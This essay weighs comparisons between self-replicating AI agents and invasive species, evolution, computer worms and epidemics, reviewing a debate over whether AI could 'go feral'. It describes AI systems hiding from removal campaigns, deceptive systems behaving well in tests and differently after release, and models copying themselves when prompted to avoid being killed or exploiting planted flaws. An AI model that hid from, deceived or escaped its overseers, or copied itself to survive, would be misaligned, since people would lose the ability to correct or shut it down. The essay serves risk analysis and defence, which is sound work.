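Some ecologists object to the way invasion biology treats foreign species. In 2011 Mark Davis and 18 colleagues argued in *Don't judge species on their origins*, a comment in *Nature*, that managers should ask whether a species does harm rather than whether it is native. They noted that the mountain pine beetle, the insect suspected of killing the most trees in North America, is native. They also described the long campaign against tamarisks, foreign shrubs in which the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher now nests in the American Southwest.

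Daniel Simberloff and 140 other scientists replied in Nature that most conservation biologists oppose only the introduced species that do harm. They added that harm can take decades to appear, as it did with the Brazilian pepper shrub in Florida. In *The natives are restless, but not often and mostly when disturbed* (2012), Simberloff and colleagues reported that an established foreign plant in the United States was about 40 times as likely as a native one to be called invasive. That figure depends on which plants people call invasive, so prejudice against foreign plants could have inflated it, but prejudice seems unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference.

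A species' origin seems to be a useful first guide when little else is known about it, but not a good reason to keep fighting a species that turns out to be harmless. For an AI agent, the closest counterpart to origin is who made it and whether it arrived with permission. Screeners who trusted agents from well-known companies would have cleared the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, while rejecting every open-weight model would exclude many that can't copy themselves.

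Foreign species are riskier on average partly because local plants and animals have no experience of them. An agent with a new ability is unfamiliar in a similar way, whoever built it, because administrators haven't yet adjusted their defences. A new ability is therefore a better reason for extra caution than the developer's name or country.

### Bred by people or evolving in the wild

Agents could also become more dangerous by evolving after a release. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of this in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. Its abstract distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which AI systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems compete in an open environment, and the ones that spread best become common whether or not anyone wants them.

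The paper argues that an ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception. Some of the evidence comes from Tierra, a simulation Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how some programs evolved into parasites that used their neighbours to avoid the resource-intensive steps of copying themselves. The neighbours then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed. The article also reports several of the paper's caveats, including that known agents can't fully replicate themselves, that people still maintain the systems AI runs on, and that catastrophe is less likely in the breeder scenario.

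However, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't think breeding is safe. Farmers chose animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, but developers choose AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help the systems deceive people or get around controls.

Their other main argument is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that 10 copies in a population of 10,000 are unusually good at hiding. Each week, both kinds triple in number, and defenders then remove 90% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hiders. The number of ordinary copies falls by 70% a week, while the number of hiders grows by 50%.

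| Weeks of removal | Ordinary copies | Good hiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 577 | 577 |
| 17 | 0 | 9,853 | 9,853 |

After five weeks the campaign would appear to have removed 99% of the population. Twelve weeks later the population would be almost back to its original size, and every copy would be hard to find.

The example suggests that control over AI reproduction can be imperfect as long as defenders remove the hardest-to-find copies faster than those copies multiply. This is a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which is that control has to be complete. If defenders removed 70% of the hiders each week, the hiders would also shrink, by 10% a week, and the whole population would die out. But defenders can't be sure that they have found the best hiders yet, and agents that plan may produce better ones sooner than chance mutations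 would.

### The case that AI is domesticated

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from evolution in the wild because AI systems don't reproduce independently of people, and people choose which ones succeed. They therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. They accept that AI that "went feral", reproducing without supervision and competing to survive, could be a grave danger.

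Boudry applied this argument to the PNAS paper in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and PNAS published a shorter version as a commentary in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had said in the PNAS paper that so many users copy and change open-weight models that the result resembles an ecosystem. Boudry compares those users to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan. The PNAS paper also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own software. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have descendants. Boudry adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

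The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent may be able to rent servers or break into them. The comparison with farmers is stronger, but only partly reassuring. Boudry accepts that criminals could breed AI for harmful purposes, and attributes that harm to human intentions. But an escaped agent that is good at hiding would be just as hard to catch whether a criminal or natural selection had made it that way. Domesticated animals can also do harm after they escape, as feral goats and cats have on many islands.

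*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, which could leave rare catastrophic failures undetected. For example, 1,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, but the failure would happen about 100 times if customers then gave the agent a million tasks. The commentary *Evolving AI* (2026) adds that a deceptive system might behave well in a closed test and differently after release.

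The reply also says that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting flaws in other computers. The studies it cites give less support than this wording suggests. In the Fudan study, 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Such a prompt tells the model to survive, though it doesn't mention copying. The break-ins come from Palisade's tests, in which researchers planted the flaws and told the agents to replicate. Both studies show that AI systems can copy themselves, but neither shows a population evolving without human direction.

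Finally, the reply cites the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers that this principle tends to ignore the benefits people lose when they reject a technology, as with nuclear power. Boudry also points out that breeders judged dogs by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a developer may run millions of copies of a flawed model, far more than the one bad litter that resulted from a breeder's mistake.

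### What evidence would settle it

The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Boudry expects that AI will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. They disagree mainly about how soon that could happen and how bad it would be. Boudry expects a long arms race with no winner, and observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That is only mildly reassuring, because a parasite can do enormous damage without wiping out its host. For example, the virus that Australia released in 1950 killed more than 90% of the rabbits.

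Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking whether an agent system meets five conditions: it can create new instances by itself, pass on lasting changes, generate variation, face selection and act on the outside world. They also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model changes. These records could help settle the dispute by letting researchers compare early copies with later ones.

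The clearest evidence for Müller and colleagues' claim would be a population of agents, outside any test, whose copies became harder to remove over several generations without anyone selecting for that. Researchers would need to run early and late copies against the same defences, because the defences might have got worse. They would also need to distinguish inherited changes from plans that each copy made afresh. The backup page on DseWiki is evidence of planning rather than evolution. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, notes from earlier agents raised later agents' success rates. This is a form of inheritance, but the researchers chose the task and ran the test.

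Boudry's view would gain support if escaped agents stopped once their owners no longer paid for them, or if a long-lived population got no better at hiding despite repeated removals. The self-funding agents on Spore.fun could provide some evidence for either side. If their lineages survive because people like their tokens, people are still doing the selecting, but if the survivors are those best at keeping servers running against their hosts' wishes, the project is closer to an ecosystem.

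On present evidence, Boudry is right that AI isn't yet evolving in the wild, because no one has found a self-sustaining population of agents for selection to act on. But that is weak evidence about the next few years. It also doesn't show that a release is safe, because an invasion can happen without evolution. Austin's rabbits spread with traits they already had, and the Toronto worm adapted its attacks to each machine without any change to its model.

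### Computer worms and epidemics

Boudry thinks computer viruses are the closest counterpart to feral AI. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems. Epidemics are another possible model, and each comparison is useful for different questions.

| Question | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Should anyone release this agent, and in what numbers? | Introduced species |
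| How quickly will owners patch and clean their machines? | Computer worms |
| How many machines or agents need protection to stop the spread? | Epidemics |
| Could a company's own agent become an independent population? | Transmissible cancers |

Worms provide the most direct evidence about how software spreads and how people respond. Current AI prototypes are slow by comparison. The Slammer worm of 2003 doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene. The Toronto worm's average doubling time is 1.6 days, about 16,000 times longer, because it has to reason about each target and sometimes install a large model. A defender who noticed it on its first day would have some time to act.

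The history of worms also suggests that defences last when they require no effort from users. 极客公园 reports that people stopped worrying about infections like the Panda worm, which spread across China in late 2006, after Windows began to update itself, browsers isolated web pages and app stores checked programs. The cleaning campaigns against Conficker, by contrast, relied on users to act.

The comparison is less useful for predicting how an AI worm would react to those defences. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, so a defender who has dealt with one copy knows how to deal with the rest. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, explains that future malware could use AI to make decisions that human hackers usually make. An adaptive worm might find a way around a new defence before most people had installed it. Boudry is encouraged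 that decades of conflict between virus writers and defenders haven't led to catastrophe, but both sides worked at human speed.

Epidemic models are better for working out how much protection is enough. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. In Crawley and Tanaka's simplest model, an agent survives for 1/μ intervals on average and adds κq agents in each, so

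R = κq/μ.

The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. In a simple epidemic where everyone mixes evenly, the spread stops if the protected share of hosts is greater than

(1 − 1/R)/e,

where e is the share of attacks that the protection blocks. If R is 4 and a patch always works, defenders have to patch more than 75% of machines. If the patch blocks 90% of attacks, they have to reach more than 83%. If it blocks only 70%, patching every machine wouldn't be enough, and defenders would also have to remove infected copies faster. This is the main difficulty with patching against a worm that can try several kinds of attack.

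The epidemic model fits self-copying instructions especially well because the agents that receive them are already running, just as people are already present when a flu virus arrives. According to 极客公园, these instructions can spread between agents that have different developers, different models and no software flaws, as long as text passes between them. Halving the number of agents that each one can message would roughly halve R. An R of 1.6, for example, would fall to about 0.8, and the instruction would die out.

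Invasion biologists have long weighed the possible benefits of introducing a species against the possibility that it will spread. Computer worms and epidemics are little help with the similar decision to release a useful agent, because few people have released a worm for the public's benefit and nobody seeks approval to release a flu virus for its usefulness. Invasion biologists also study populations that must find resources to survive in a new place, which is relevant to agents that must earn or steal computing power.

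Transmissible cancers, which Rainey discusses, may be a closer match than invasive species for agents that escape from a developer's own computers. These cancers, such as those in Tasmanian devils, began as an animal's own cells and became independent lineages that pass between animals. An agent that a company runs on its own network similarly starts inside the defences, often with valid passwords. Border checks would miss it, so the company would have to limit what its own agents can reach and watch for copies that nobody ordered.
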